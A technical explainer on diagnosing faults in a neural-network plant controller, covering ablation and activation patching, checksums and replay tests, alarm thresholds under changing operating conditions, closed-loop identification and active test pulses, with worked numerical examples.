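An ablation test removes a component's contribution and measures the change in the output. *Mechanistic Interpretability of Deep Neural Networks* (2026) lists three common versions: replacing the activation with zero, with its average over a data set, or with its value on a different input. Unlike tests that move a valve, all three can run on a copy of the controller without affecting the plant. To detect corrupted memory, the engineer has to copy the weights from the running controller, not from the original file on disk.

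Take a stored input with x = 0.8 and d = 2. In the healthy controller, the feedback group contributes −0.64 and the disturbance group −0.8. Under fault C, the disturbance group contributes 0. Setting each group's contribution to zero gives these commands:

| Group removed | Healthy controller | Controller with fault C |
|---|---|---|
| None | −1.44 | −0.64 |
| Feedback | −0.80 | 0 |
| Disturbance | −0.64 | −0.64 |

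Removing the feedback group changes the healthy and faulty commands by 0.64 each. Removing the disturbance group changes the healthy command by 0.8 but doesn't change the faulty one, so the fault must affect the response to the disturbance d.

Activation patching narrows this down further by copying an activation from one run into another. Asiaee (2026), in *Certified Interventional Fidelity*, gives the usual score:

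recovery = (patched output − faulty output) / (healthy output − faulty output)

A recovery score of 0 means the patch changed nothing, and 1 means it fully restored the healthy output. In this example, the engineer runs the same input through the suspect controller and a trusted copy, then patches g = 0.8 from the trusted copy into the suspect controller. If the suspect controller has lost the weight from d to g, the command returns to −1.44 and the score is 1. If it has lost the weight from g to the command, the command stays at −0.64 and the score is 0. Patching f instead gives a score of 0 in either case.

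Researchers more often patch between two inputs to the same network. In the healthy controller, the engineer could compare d = 2 with d = 0 at the same temperature and confirm that copying g accounts for the whole difference between the two commands. Under fault C, both inputs give a command of −0.64, which already shows that the controller does not respond to d. The patching score is undefined in this case because there is no difference to recover.

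*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) lists several ways patching can mislead. A patch may copy correlated variables together or create a combination of activations that never occurs in normal operation. Several parts of the network may perform the same function. The paper recommends making controlled changes to the input and patching unrelated components for comparison.

Testing one component at a time can also miss joint effects. *Can Neural Networks Learn by Experimenting on Themselves?* (2026) notes that ranking components individually can miss those whose importance depends on others. This happens in the example controller when its command cannot go below −1. With x = 1 and d = 2, both groups have an activation of 0.8 and the command is at its limit. Removing either group alone changes the command by only 0.2, to −0.8, while removing both changes it by 1, to 0.

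One stored input can prove that two copies differ, but estimating a component's average importance takes many. Asiaee's simplest formula requires 738 randomly chosen tests to estimate an average recovery to within 0.05 with 95% confidence. An engineer who checks the result repeatedly and stops when it looks good needs a wider confidence interval. The average also depends on which inputs and patches the engineer samples. For example, if most of the stored inputs have d = 0, the disturbance group will seem unimportant.

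### When gradients replace patching

Each activation patch needs its own pass through the network. Attribution patching estimates the effects of all components from a single backward pass, by multiplying the slope of the command with respect to each activation by the change in that activation:

estimated effect = (∂u/∂g) × (g_new − g_old)

The estimate is exact for a linear controller but can be far off near a limit, where the slope describes only very small changes. The table shows the effect of setting g to zero when x = 1 and d = 2, for controllers with no limit, a smooth limit (tanh) and a hard limit at −1. The last column adds a correction for curvature.

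| Limit on the command | Exact effect | Gradient estimate | With second-order correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Smooth | 0.26 | 0.12 | 0.21 |
| Hard | 0.20 | 0 | 0 |

In *When Attribution Patching Lies*, Zhang and Wang (2026) found that most of the error in attribution patching on language models comes from the nonlinear response of the layers after the component, rather than from the component's own curvature. Correcting only for the component's curvature made the estimates worse. Their correction measures curvature through the rest of the network and requires one extra backward pass. They split changes that are too large for this correction into several smaller steps.

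On one task with the language model GPT-2, the error for the five most important components fell from 18% to 12% with a single correction and to 3% with five steps. On another task, with Pythia-410M, a single correction raised the error from 22% to 47%, while five steps lowered it to 18%.

They also divide the size of the correction by the gradient estimate to get a reliability score. In the Pythia model, a score above 0.3 flagged 89% of the components whose estimates were off by more than half, although only 36% of the flagged components had errors that large. The smooth limit in the table scores 0.74, a clear warning. The correction fails at the hard limit because the command is completely flat there, so there is no curvature to measure. Five steps would give 0.16, much closer to the true 0.20, because the last step starts below the limit.

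Two other methods from 2026 use a few exact patches to correct the gradient estimates. *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements* (Zhang, Zheng and Wang, 2026) reports that many components' errors have the same sign. Its method measures a small sample exactly and shifts the remaining estimates by the sample's median error. On a 9-billion-parameter language model, this reduced the average error by 17% to 26% compared with spending the same computing time on exact patches of the components that seemed most important. Each component's error also tends to be similar across inputs for the same task, so corrections can be learned from earlier inputs. These cut the error in average effects by 75% to 79% on a factual recall task.

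*Mechanistic Tomography* (Erramilli, 2026) fits a single scaling factor to the gradient estimates and tests it on patches left out of the fit. In one experiment, this raised the share of variation explained from 82% to 96%. If a clear error remains, the paper recommends measuring pairs of components. A scaling factor cannot help at the hard limit in the example, because the gradient estimate there is zero for both groups. Measuring the pair would show that removing both has a much larger effect than the two separate tests suggest.

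These approximations are unnecessary for a typical plant controller. At 0.1 milliseconds per pass, patching 500 hidden units one by one takes 50 milliseconds for each stored input, or under a minute for 1,000 inputs. Exact patching is the better choice unless the controller is as large as the robot models, which have billions of parameters.

### Replaying stored inputs and checking the weights

Two simpler checks detect fault C without knowledge of hidden units. The first is a replay test, in which the engineer runs stored inputs through the suspect controller and compares its commands with those of a trusted copy. For x = 0.8 and d = 2, the expected command is −1.44 and the suspect controller gives −0.64.

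The replay works whatever the plant is doing, even when d = 0 and the plant data show no trace of fault C. An hourly replay would find the fault within an hour. It would also cause almost no false alarms, because the same weights and inputs give the same command apart from rounding.

The test can catch a fault only if the stored inputs exercise the part of the network that changed. If every stored input had d = 0, both controllers would give −0.64 at x = 0.8 and the test would miss the fault. An engineer should store inputs from every operating mode, with each measurement at high and low values. If the controller has memory, the engineer should also store its internal state.

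A checksum can detect a changed weight even if no stored input uses that weight. Software computes a short code from all the weights and compares it with the code of the approved version. *SANAI* (2026) describes a hardware version that stores check bits in the least significant bits of the weights and needs no extra weight memory. This version detects any single flipped bit. Another design in the same paper misses every flip of a weight's sign bit, although such a flip can reverse the controller's response to an input.

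A checksum can detect only errors in the stored weights. *Repair Brain Damage* (2026) distinguishes these from errors made during the calculation, which leave the weights intact. A controller can also stop responding to d because a broken software link always delivers d = 0, even though the weights and replay results are correct. To detect this fault, the trusted copy has to run alongside the plant and read measurements taken upstream of the broken link.

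The table compares checks for different causes of the same symptom, a command that does not respond to d. It assumes the stored inputs include d = 2.

| Cause | Checksum | Replay | Trusted copy on live data | Ablation on an offline copy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lost weight before or after the hidden layer | Detects | Detects | Detects when d is not 0 | Detects |
| Broken link delivers d = 0 | Misses | Misses | Detects when d is not 0 | Misses |
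| Brief calculation error | Misses | Detects only if it recurs | Detects if the command changes | Misses |
| Controller never learned to use d | Misses | Misses | Misses | Shows that d has no effect |

In the last row, the trusted copy has the same defect as the controller, so every comparison between them passes. Ablation can reveal the defect without a trusted copy, but only if the engineer knows that the controller should respond to d. Input attribution would show the same thing with less work.

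For routine detection of changed weights, the checksum and the replay are better than internal analysis because they require fewer resources and their thresholds do not depend on the statistics of healthy operation. A biased sensor or a weak actuator affects neither check, so if both pass while the plant is operating abnormally, the stored network is probably not the cause.

### Finding where the network changed

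Internal analysis locates the fault. A failed checksum shows that the weights, or one block of them, have changed, and a failed replay shows that the change affects the command. Ablation and patching then show that the change is in the response to the disturbance, and whether it comes before or after the hidden layer.

If a trusted copy of the weights is available, subtracting it from the current weights is even simpler. For fault C, the only difference would be one weight, changed from 0.4 to 0, and its position in the network would identify the input. Patching is more useful when many weights have changed, for example after an update that trained the old version further. Most of those changes may have little effect on the command, and patching can pick out the ones that matter.

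Patching between two versions works only if their hidden units still correspond. If an engineer trains a new controller from scratch, its unit 17 may do something different from unit 17 in the old one. Copying activations between them would then produce a meaningless command. The engineer can still ablate each network separately, but has to work out which components play similar roles.

Most published tests of these methods use language models. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?* (2026) applies activation patching to robot policies, which control physical equipment, but it studies how the policies use instructions rather than how they respond to damage.

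*Reading constraints inside a controller's language model*, a researcher's blog post, examines a language model that explains a model predictive controller's decisions to an operator. The researcher found an internal feature that responds to descriptions of a constraint that limits the controller, such as a saturated ventilation valve. When the researcher removed this feature, the model still named the right constraint but no longer described it as limiting. The language model does not set the valves, so the experiment identifies a concept used in the explanations but does not examine the controller itself.

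## Keeping the alarm valid when normal operation changes

An engineer sets an alarm threshold from a reference period, so the threshold is valid only while healthy operation resembles that period. Suppose the reference period for the example plant is in winter, when d averages 0 with a standard deviation of 0.5. The attribution score of d is −0.4d, which averages 0 with a standard deviation of 0.2, so three-standard-deviation limits are at ±0.6. In summer, a warmer feed raises the average of d to 2. The controller correctly cancels the disturbance, but the score of d averages −0.8, and 84% of healthy samples fall below the lower limit. At one sample every three minutes, that is about 400 false alarms a day.

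The winter limits would also miss fault C, in which the controller loses its weight on d. This fault returns the score of d to 0, exactly its winter average, and moves the scores of the two temperature sensors by only 1.6 standard deviations. The alarm, which would sound for most of the summer while the controller worked, would therefore stop when this fault occurred.

### What the threshold assumes

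For the threshold to stay valid, healthy future values of the statistic must follow the distribution seen in the reference period. This is a form of stationarity. Statisticians often use a weaker definition, which requires only a constant mean and a constant covariance between samples a given number of steps apart. *Investigating the performance of the Phase II Hotelling T2 chart* (Ahmadi Nadi, Celano and Steiner, 2025) also uses this definition. It is enough if the data are Gaussian. Otherwise, the share of healthy values above the threshold can change even if the mean and variance stay the same.

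Conformal thresholds avoid the Gaussian assumption but still require future healthy scores to come from the same distribution as the calibration scores. *Spatio-Temporal Attention Graph Neural Network* (2026) uses a conformal threshold for industrial monitoring. With a sample every ten seconds, it should give about one false alarm every three hours if that requirement is met.

Few plants meet this condition all year, but many meet a weaker one. The distribution may be constant within each operating mode, such as one product grade at one production rate. Or it may be constant for a given value of the measured disturbances, so that all healthy days with d = 2 have the same distribution.

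### Healthy changes that move the scores

*Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (Hodge, Paterson and Habli, 2025) defines covariate shift as a change in a model's inputs that leaves the correct output for each input unchanged. Its examples include a loosening sensor mount, a software error that mixes up Celsius and Fahrenheit, and heavier rain than the designers expected. A plant operator would want an alarm for the first two but not for the rain, so detecting a shift is not enough to identify a fault.

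*Open-Ended Scenario Reasoning for Specialist Model Adaptation* (2026) lists sensor drift, feedstock changes, maintenance and switches of control policy as sources of change in process plants. It notes that taking new samples, analysing them in a laboratory and retraining the model can take hours or days, during which the model's estimates stay biased.

The table shows how common changes would affect the scores in the example plant, where the controller reads each temperature as a deviation from the setpoint. Unless stated otherwise, d = 0.

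| Change | Effect on the attribution scores |
|---|---|
| Operator raises the setpoint by 1 | y1 and y2 jump to +0.6 and +0.2, then settle at +0.12 and +0.04 because the higher temperature needs constant heating |
| New product grade releases heat that adds 0.2 to the temperature per step | y1 and y2 settle at −0.24 and −0.08 |
| Start-up from 5 below the setpoint | y1 and y2 start at +3 and +1 and halve at every step |
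| Wear weakens the actuator by 10%, with d = 2 | y1 and y2 settle at −0.05 and −0.02 |
| Recalibration removes an old offset of +0.1 from y1 | y1 moves from −0.024 to 0, and y2 from +0.012 to 0 |
| Retraining changes the sensor weights from 0.6 and 0.2 to 0.4 and 0.4 | y1's scores shrink by a third and y2's double |

Wear produces the same pattern as fault B, only smaller. No statistical test can determine when wear becomes a fault, so the engineer has to choose how much lost strength is acceptable.

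Retraining is a particular problem for attribution. In the example, the new controller gives almost the same commands as the old one, so a detector that uses only plant data would register no change, but the attribution monitor needs a new reference period after every update. Some controllers update themselves often. *Integrated Online Monitoring and Adaptation of Process Model Predictive Controllers* (2026) describes a controller with a T² monitor that retunes the controller when the statistic gets too high and refits the plant model if retuning does not help.

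### The shift caused by deployment

Putting a learned controller into service also changes the data, because its actions affect what it measures next. Suppose the plant's old controller was u = −0.4x and ignored d. With d = 2, the temperature settled at 1.33. If the engineer runs the learned controller on recordings made under the old one, the scores of y1 and y2 average −0.8 and −0.27. Once the learned controller runs the plant, the temperature and both scores settle at 0.

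*Learning Changes the World and Then What Was Learned has Changed* (Lippi, 2026) analyses networks trained offline and then placed in a control loop. Problems can start before deployment, because the training data usually come from a plant that another controller is keeping stable, and that controller's commands respond to unmeasured disturbances. The network can then learn traces of those disturbances as if they were part of the plant's behaviour, which Lippi calls the closed-loop identification error.

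After deployment, a frozen network with imperfect weights moves the plant away from the states in its training data, which causes the action error. Letting the network keep learning reduces this error but introduces a tracking error, because the best weights depend on the plant's state, which keeps changing.

Lippi tested this on a simulated joint that stiffens as it moves further. The network learned from 150 samples of small movements, in which the stiffening was negligible, and then had to help a conventional controller make large ones. With the network frozen, 64 of 100 runs diverged. In the other 36, the mean squared tracking error was 0.12. The error was 0.20 for the conventional controller alone and 0.004 with a network that kept learning with a cap on each update. Without the cap, the error rose to 19.

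A training method that removed the identification error did not solve the problem, since the frozen network still distorted the size of the movements by 48%. However, the task changed at the same time as the network went into service. Larger movements would have exposed the missing stiffness anyway, so the 64% does not measure the effect of deployment alone.

A monitor's reference period must therefore start after the learned controller has taken over and the plant has settled. Data from the six months when operators at ENEOS Materials approved each action by hand would be a poor reference, because their decisions were part of the control loop.

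### Correlated samples

A long reference period may contain less information than its sample count suggests. If each sample resembles the one before it, the number of independent samples that would estimate a mean equally well is about

N_eff = N(1 − ρ)/(1 + ρ)

where ρ is the correlation between successive samples. *Effective Sample Size and Generalization Bounds for Temporal Networks* (2025) uses this formula for data in which the correlation fades by the same factor at every step. In the example plant, deviations halve at every step, so ρ = 0.5 and 1,000 samples are worth about 333. At ρ = 0.9 they would be worth only 53. For other patterns of correlation, *A Framework for Initial Transient Detection and Statistical Assessment of Convergence* (2025) divides N by 1 + 2Σ(1 − k/N)ρₖ, where ρₖ is the correlation between samples k steps apart.

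Faster sampling barely helps. At one sample every three minutes, collecting 1,000 samples takes 50 hours. Sampling every second would give 180,000 samples in the same time, but if deviations still halved every three minutes, those samples would be equivalent to only about 347 independent ones.

Ignoring the correlation between samples can cause many false alarms when the statistic is an average. With ρ = 0.5, the standard deviation of the average of 1,000 scores is 1.7 times what the formula for independent samples predicts. A limit meant to be at three standard deviations is actually at 1.7, which raises the false alarm rate from 0.27% to 8%. Alarms on single samples are affected less, because extreme values cluster less than ordinary ones. For Gaussian data with ρ = 0.5, 1,000 samples give about as good an estimate of how often the statistic exceeds three standard deviations as 870 independent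 ones.

Ahmadi Nadi and colleagues found the same problem with T² charts. Charts designed for one false alarm every 370 inspections raised false alarms more often as the correlation increased. Correcting the covariance matrix restores the intended rate but makes shifts harder to detect. In one simulation, each inspection took three readings of three variables, and all three variables shifted by half the standard deviation of the noise. Detection took 31 inspections on average with independent readings and 154 with a correlation of 0.7.

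Correlation also makes it harder to tell whether a threshold has stopped working. A month with twice the expected false alarms could be chance if the alarms came in a few clusters. Zhai, Cheng and Wu (2026) derive a test for this in *Conformal Coverage for Time Series*, using a standard error calculated from blocks of consecutive samples. *Predictive inference for time series* (2025) cites a bound that can help in planning the length of the reference period. The bound on a conformal threshold's loss of accuracy grows with the square root of the ratio of the mixing time to the number of samples. The mixing time is roughly how long the plant's past continues to affect its behavior, so a plant with four times the mixing time needs four times as much data to keep the same bound.

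### Separate references for each mode

The simplest remedy for a plant with several modes is a separate reference and threshold for each mode. Suppose the example plant spends half its time with d near 0 and half with d near 2. A reference pooled over both modes gives the score of d a mean of −0.4 and a standard deviation of 0.45, so fault C, which sets the score to 0, looks normal. With a reference for the summer mode alone, a score of 0 is four standard deviations from the mean.

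*Product-Aware Deep Autoencoders for Robust Process Monitoring in Multi-Product Cyber-Physical Systems* (Islam and Carden, 2026) compared the two approaches on an extended Tennessee Eastman simulation with three product mixes. The detector was a network that raises an alarm when it reconstructs new measurements badly. Training one network per product raised the average F1 over 28 faults from 0.46 to 0.53.

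They also switched the product without signalling the change to the monitor. The pooled network detected as few as 2 of 9 switches, while the product-specific networks detected all of them. This is a weak test of fault detection because the pooled network had learned every product as normal, but it does show how strongly a product-specific monitor reacts to the wrong mode label. If the monitor receives a planned change an hour late, it will raise false alarms during that time.

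The main drawback of setting a separate threshold for each operating mode is the amount of data it requires. At one sample every three minutes, the 14 months needed to verify a false alarm rate of 0.05% would become nearly six years for a plant that divides its time equally between five grades. Another option is to estimate only the mean and spread in each mode, then pool the standardized scores to set one threshold. This needs less data but assumes that the distribution has the same shape in every mode. *Self-learning sparse PCA for multimode process monitoring* (2021) instead reduces storage by blending covariance information from the previous mode into the T² statistic for the new one. Start-ups and transitions still need their own reference, or the monitor has to ignore them.

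### Conditioning on measured disturbances

When conditions vary continuously, the engineer can predict each healthy score from the measured disturbances and monitor the difference between the actual and predicted scores. In the example plant, the predicted score of d is −0.4d. Without a fault, the difference is 0 in both seasons, and it rises to 0.8 under fault C when d = 2. The predicted scores of y1 and y2 are 0 for any d, so their differences under fault B are still −0.40 and −0.13.

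The method fails if the engineer conditions on a variable that the fault affects. Under fault B, the controller changes its command to compensate for the weak actuator. A monitor that conditions on the command will then change the scores it treats as normal, and may miss the fault. Setpoints and feed measurements are safer to condition on.

*Continuous Test-time Domain Adaptation for Efficient Fault Detection under Evolving Operating Conditions* (Sun and Fink, 2025) presents TARD, a detector that makes this distinction. It adapts to inlet conditions, such as the flows of air and water, but not to other sensor readings or valve positions. Sun and Fink tested it on recordings from two facilities that pump mixtures of gas and liquid. The table shows F1 scores for three faults at the second facility.

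| Fault | No adaptation | Adapting to all data | TARD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Air leak | 0.62 | 0.36 | 0.76 |
| Air blockage | All methods did well | All methods did well | 0.94 |
| Diverted flow | 0.11 | 0.51 | 0.69 |

Adapting to all the data made the air leak harder to detect, probably because the detector learned to treat the leak as normal. It still made diverted flow much easier to detect than no adaptation did. These results don't involve attribution scores, but an engineer predicting healthy scores faces the same choice of variables. The approach also requires an instrument for each important disturbance, and a faulty instrument will distort the expected scores.

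### References and thresholds that move

When no mode label or instrument records a healthy change, the engineer can let the reference follow recent data, for example by comparing today's scores with their average over the past month. Another option is to weight some reference samples more heavily, as *Adaptive Conformal Anomaly Detection with Time Series Foundation Models for Signal Monitoring* (2026) does. According to *Predictive inference for time series*, such weights depend on knowing how the data have shifted, which is rarely possible.

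An adaptive conformal threshold adjusts itself after every sample. Lin, Dutta and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Monitoring for Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems in Out-of-Distribution Scenarios*, use a version that adjusts the target error rate. Atarmla (2026), in *The Price of Self-Calibration*, analyses a simpler one that moves the threshold q directly:

q(next) = q + η(e − α)

Here e is 1 if the sample raised an alarm and 0 otherwise, α is the intended alarm rate, and η sets how fast the threshold adjusts. With α = 0.05% and η = 0.5 standard deviations, each alarm raises the threshold by about 0.5 standard deviations and each sample without an alarm lowers it by 0.00025. As long as the threshold stays bounded, the long-run alarm rate equals α, whatever the distribution of the data.

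That guarantee is weaker than it sounds because, as Atarmla points out, it follows from the arithmetic of the update and holds just as well when the plant has a fault. Lin and colleagues predicted race car collisions, so their monitor could soon check each prediction against what happened. A plant monitor usually can't check whether an alarm was false, so it adapts to true alarms too.

Feedback on whether runs succeed makes a large difference. *Streaming Failure Forecasting* (Jadhav, Beriwala and colleagues, 2026) studied failure monitors for robots. After the task and policy version changed, a frozen monitor scored a failed run as riskier than a successful one only 54% of the time, close to chance. Refitting the monitor's last layer after each run, using the run's outcome, raised this to 66%. In simulation, a monitor whose alarm threshold was adjusted only after successful runs flagged 94%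 of failures, with false alarms on 8% of successes. Adjusting the threshold after every run lowered the share of failures flagged to 29%.

When the task stayed the same, the monitor that kept learning scored 0.56, below the frozen monitor's 0.62. A continuous plant also has no runs that end in success or failure, so the labels would have to come from inspections, laboratory results or maintenance records. *Open-Ended Scenario Reasoning for Specialist Model Adaptation* uses shift logs and maintenance records to correct a model's estimates. It limits the size of each correction and returns to the original model when the evidence is unclear.

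Without labels, both freezing a detector and adapting it carry risks. In *Self-Poisoning in Adaptive Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Balachandran (2026) tested detectors on image, text and document data. Frozen thresholds meant to give 10% false alarms gave 19%. Detectors that stored suspected outliers and used them to judge new data filled their stores with normal samples, and their AUC fell by 0.16 on average when outliers were rare and came in bursts. Detectors that added to a store of normal examples, which is closer to a moving reference, lost only 0.03.

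Balachandran protects the outlier store by testing each new entry against a frozen set of healthy data, so earlier mistakes cannot affect later decisions. An engineer could protect a moving reference in the same way. But if the frozen set came from winter, a strict test would reject healthy summer data, and loosening the test would admit slow faults. Balachandran also proves that healthy drift and contamination by faults can produce identical unlabelled data, so no test can always separate them.

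### Choosing how fast to adapt

The main danger of a moving reference is that it absorbs slow faults. With the adaptive threshold above, a fault that raises the statistic by δ produces about δ/η extra alarms in total, however long it lasts. A sensor fault that grows to five standard deviations therefore causes about ten extra alarms. If it grows over ten days, these stand out against the two or three expected false alarms, but if it grows over 100 days, they are spread among 24 expected false alarms. The alarm rate then returns to normal, even though the fault remains.

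The evidence is still in the threshold, which has risen by five standard deviations. The engineer should record the threshold's value and set a separate alarm on its total change since the reference period.

No method can remove the problem entirely. If the monitor must tolerate healthy drift of up to v per day in either direction, a fault that moves the statistic more slowly than v looks exactly like healthy drift. Atarmla shows that even a fault at twice that speed can go undetected. If healthy drift lowers the statistic by v per day while a fault raises it by 2v, the statistic rises by v per day, which the monitor has to accept. This is true however large the fault eventually becomes, as long as the only limit on healthy drift is its speed.

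A reference that averages the last W days lags behind a steady drift by half its window, so a healthy drift of speed v opens a gap of vW/2 between the current score and the reference. If the alarm sounds at a gap of h, W should be slightly shorter than 2h/v. A longer window causes false alarms from healthy drift, and a shorter one makes the alarm miss more faults than necessary.

Suppose d rises from 0 to 2 over 90 days, moving its score by 0.0089 a day, and the monitor raises an alarm when the daily average differs from the reference by 0.3. The longest usable window is 67 days, so 60 is a reasonable choice. A fault that moves the score by 0.08 a day for ten days, with no healthy drift, would trigger the alarm after about four days. With a seven-day window, the gap would reach only 0.28, too little to trigger the alarm. If a fault that matters could move the score more slowly than 2v, the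 engineer needs another source of evidence, such as a second instrument or regular inspections.

The engineer should apply the rule to each score separately, because not every score drifts. In the example plant, the scores of y1 and y2 average 0 in every season, so they can keep fixed references. Suppose the instrument that measures d drifts upward by 2 over 120 days. The score of d moves more slowly than it does in a normal seasonal change, so its moving reference absorbs the fault. But the controller responds to the false reading by cooling the plant. The temperature settles at −0.8, and the scores of y1 and y2 move to +0.48 and +0.16. Averaged over 1,000 samples, y1's score would be more than 25 standard deviations from its fixed reference, even after allowing for correlation.

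### Classical methods under changing conditions

T² on the raw measurements has the same weakness as attribution scores, because the summer value of d is four standard deviations from its winter mean. A CUSUM on d would be worse, because it adds up the shift at every sample. Both need separate or moving references, with the same risk of treating a slow fault as normal operation.

Methods that model the effect of the inputs avoid much of the problem. The plant model's prediction residual averages 0 in both winter and summer because the prediction already includes d. It also stays near 0 during start-up and after retraining, provided the plant model still holds. Wear changes the plant, so it does shift the residual. The method still fails when no instrument measures a change. For example, the extra reaction heat from a new product grade leaves a residual of 0.2. That heat does not affect the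 parity check y1 − y2, but recalibrating a sensor does.

Tracking the average slopes as well as the scores can give attribution some of the same protection, because the slope for d is the same in both seasons and changes only under fault C. For a neural network, the monitor still needs reference slopes for each mode, which the replay test does not require.

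## Using deliberate tests to separate causes

A monitor can raise a correct alarm without showing which fault caused it, because different faults can produce the same recorded measurements and commands. To tell the faults apart, an engineer may need an intervention, which is a deliberate change to the plant, a simulation of it or the controller's internals.

### Four levels of access

The available interventions depend on what the engineer has permission to use.

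| Access | What the engineer can do | Questions this can answer |
|---|---|---|
| Logs only | Compare measurements and commands with healthy records | Has the plant's behaviour changed? Do duplicate sensors still agree? |
| A copy of the controller | Attribute commands, replay stored inputs, alter activations | Which inputs produced this command? Have the weights changed? |
| A simulation of the plant | Inject faults and try out test signals with the controller running | What would each fault look like? Would a given test separate two of them? |
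| Permission to disturb the running plant | Move a valve or a setpoint and measure the response | How strongly does the actuator act today? |

Experiments on a copy of the controller, including ablation and patching, show only how the network turns inputs into commands. A simulation adds the plant's response, but it describes the plant as it was when the simulation was built. Measuring the plant's current response requires making a change to the running plant.

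Operators don't always gain access in this order. When a vendor supplies the controller, operators may change setpoints every day without ever having a copy of the network, so they could test a valve but not compute an attribution.

### Two causes with the same records

Under fault B, the actuator in the example plant works at half strength. With d = 2, the temperature settles at 0.67 and the command at −1.33. If the actuator were healthy but an unmeasured side reaction added 0.33 to the temperature at every step, the temperature would also settle at 0.67, the solution of x = 0.5x + 0.33, and the controller would send the same command.

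| Quantity at d = 2 | Actuator at half strength | Healthy actuator, extra heat of 0.33 |
|---|---|---|
| Temperature, y1 and y2 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| Command | −1.33 | −1.33 |
| Attribution scores of y1, y2 and d | −0.40, −0.13, −0.80 | −0.40, −0.13, −0.80 |
| Hidden activations f and g | 0.53, 0.80 | 0.53, 0.80 |
| Prediction residual | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| Estimated actuator gain | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Temperature change after raising u by 0.4 for one step | 0.10 | 0.20 |

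The controller's inputs are identical in the two cases, so every attribution and activation must be identical too. The classical methods also fail to separate the cases. The gain estimate, which correctly identified the actuator under fault B, is 0.25 in both cases because it assumes there is no unmeasured heat. An engineer who relied on it might replace a good valve and leave the side reaction running. Only the last row, which requires a test, differs between the two cases.

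In *Fault Diagnosis in Dynamical Systems*, Sheikhi, Gleizer and colleagues (2026) call a fault like the weak actuator multiplicative, because it multiplies the command, and a fault like the extra heat additive. They note that separating the two takes extra assumptions, for example about how quickly each changes. With such assumptions, a filter on a Renault test car estimated both kinds of steering fault within 0.15 seconds. But a car's steering command changes often, while a well-controlled plant may hold its command nearly constant for hours.

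The example plant's records match exactly only after it has settled. Random deviations shrink by 30% per step under fault B and by 50% in the healthy plant. With accurate sensors, about 170 samples would separate these rates by three standard errors, which takes eight and a half hours at one sample every three minutes. But this works only if the extra heat is constant and the rest of the plant has not changed. Slowly varying heat would make deviations last longer, much as a weak actuator does.

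### Identifying a plant under feedback

The same difficulty affects any attempt to learn how a plant works from its routine records. Let a be the share of a deviation that would remain after one step without control, and b the strength of the actuator. The healthy values are 0.9 and 0.5. With d = 0 the command is always −0.8x, so

x(next) = ax + b(−0.8x) + noise = (a − 0.8b)x + noise

The records therefore determine only a − 0.8b, which is 0.9 − 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.5. A plant with a = 0.7 and b = 0.25 fits equally well, since 0.7 − 0.8 × 0.25 is also 0.5. More data would make the estimate of 0.5 more precise but would never separate a from b.

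Ignoring the feedback makes the problem worse. If the engineer fitted the next temperature to the command alone, the slope would be −0.625, as though heating cooled the plant, when the true effect is +0.5. The slope is negative because the controller turns the heating down whenever the plant is warm. Enqvist's *Modeling and Learning for Dynamical Systems, Lecture 10* lists several methods that work well without feedback but give biased results with it.

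Pelckmans (2010), in *System Identification, Lecture 8*, works through a plant of this form and gives two remedies, adding an outside signal to the command and switching the controller between different settings. In the example, the plant's old controller was u = −0.4x, under which the remaining share is a − 0.4b = 0.7. Combining this with a − 0.8b = 0.5 gives a = 0.9 and b = 0.5. To measure the actuator's present strength, the engineer would have to switch back to the old controller for a while, because records from before the handover describe the actuator as it was then.

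*Estimation of Heat Transfer Coefficient in Heat Exchangers from closed-loop data* (2025) points out that prior knowledge can also help. If the engineer knows from the tank's insulation and size that a is 0.9, the passive records are enough to calculate b. Changes in d help similarly, but only if the engineer already knows how strongly d affects the temperature.

Some controllers create enough variation without a test signal. Bazanella, Gevers and Mišković prove in *Closed-loop identification of MIMO systems* that a sufficiently complex linear controller makes the plant identifiable from noise alone. For example, integral action makes the command depend on past temperatures as well as the current one, so the command is no longer a fixed multiple of x. A test signal then only shortens the experiment. The paper also shows that in a plant with many control loops, the engineer need not disturb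 every setpoint. A neural network's nonlinear response could also help, but it is nearly linear near a steady operating point.

Good control leaves little movement in the process, so the records contain less information. Lippi calls this the identifiability trap. It affects controllers that keep learning as well as engineers who fit models to the data.

### Sending a test pulse

Active fault diagnosis means adding a signal to the plant's input to reveal faults. *Input design for active fault diagnosis* (Heirung and Mesbah, 2019) gives the example of a car's brakes. A driver moving at constant speed on a straight road can't tell whether the brakes work, but can find out by tapping them lightly.

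In the example plant, the engineer can add a one-step pulse of 0.4 to the controller's command before it reaches the actuator. Compared with no pulse, the temperature at the next step is 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.20 higher if the actuator is healthy and 0.10 higher if it is at half strength. The extra heat does not affect this difference, because it is present with or without the pulse.

Noise makes a single result unreliable. If each result has a standard deviation of 0.1, the average of nine has a standard error of 0.1/√9 = 0.033, so the two possible averages are three standard errors apart. Nine pulses take 2 hours and 42 minutes if they are spaced six steps apart to let each effect fade. Alternating upward and downward pulses keeps the average temperature steady.

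The two values are three standard errors apart, so a dividing line halfway between them, at 0.15, is only 1.5 standard errors from each, and the test gives the wrong answer about 7% of the time. Cutting this error rate to 0.1% takes 36 pulses, or almost 11 hours. Nine pulses of twice the size would be just as accurate, but each would move a healthy plant's temperature by 0.4.

Holding the change for longer does not necessarily help, because the controller counteracts it. If the engineer added 0.4 to the command permanently, the temperature would settle 0.40 higher with a healthy actuator and 0.33 higher with a weak one. This gap of 0.07 is smaller than the gap of 0.10 after a single step. With the controller switched off, the temperature would settle 2 higher with a healthy actuator and 1 higher with a weak one. The engineer could easily distinguish the two, but rises that large would probably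 be unacceptable for the product.

A test pulse does not help with every fault. Under fault A, where y1 reads 2 too high, the pulse moves both readings equally, so their difference stays at 2. The pulse would reveal a frozen sensor, because that sensor's reading would not respond. For fault C, where the controller has lost its weight on d, the appropriate test is the replay test, which does not disturb the plant.

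### Designing tests for many possible faults

In a large plant, the engineer has to choose which valves to move, by how much and for how long. According to Heirung and Mesbah, a design normally starts with one model of the healthy plant and one of each fault. An optimiser then searches for a signal that makes the models' predictions differ as much as possible, while keeping the test short and the plant within its limits. A test can guarantee the right diagnosis if the noise has known bounds, but with Gaussian noise the predictions always overlap, so the test can only make an error unlikely.

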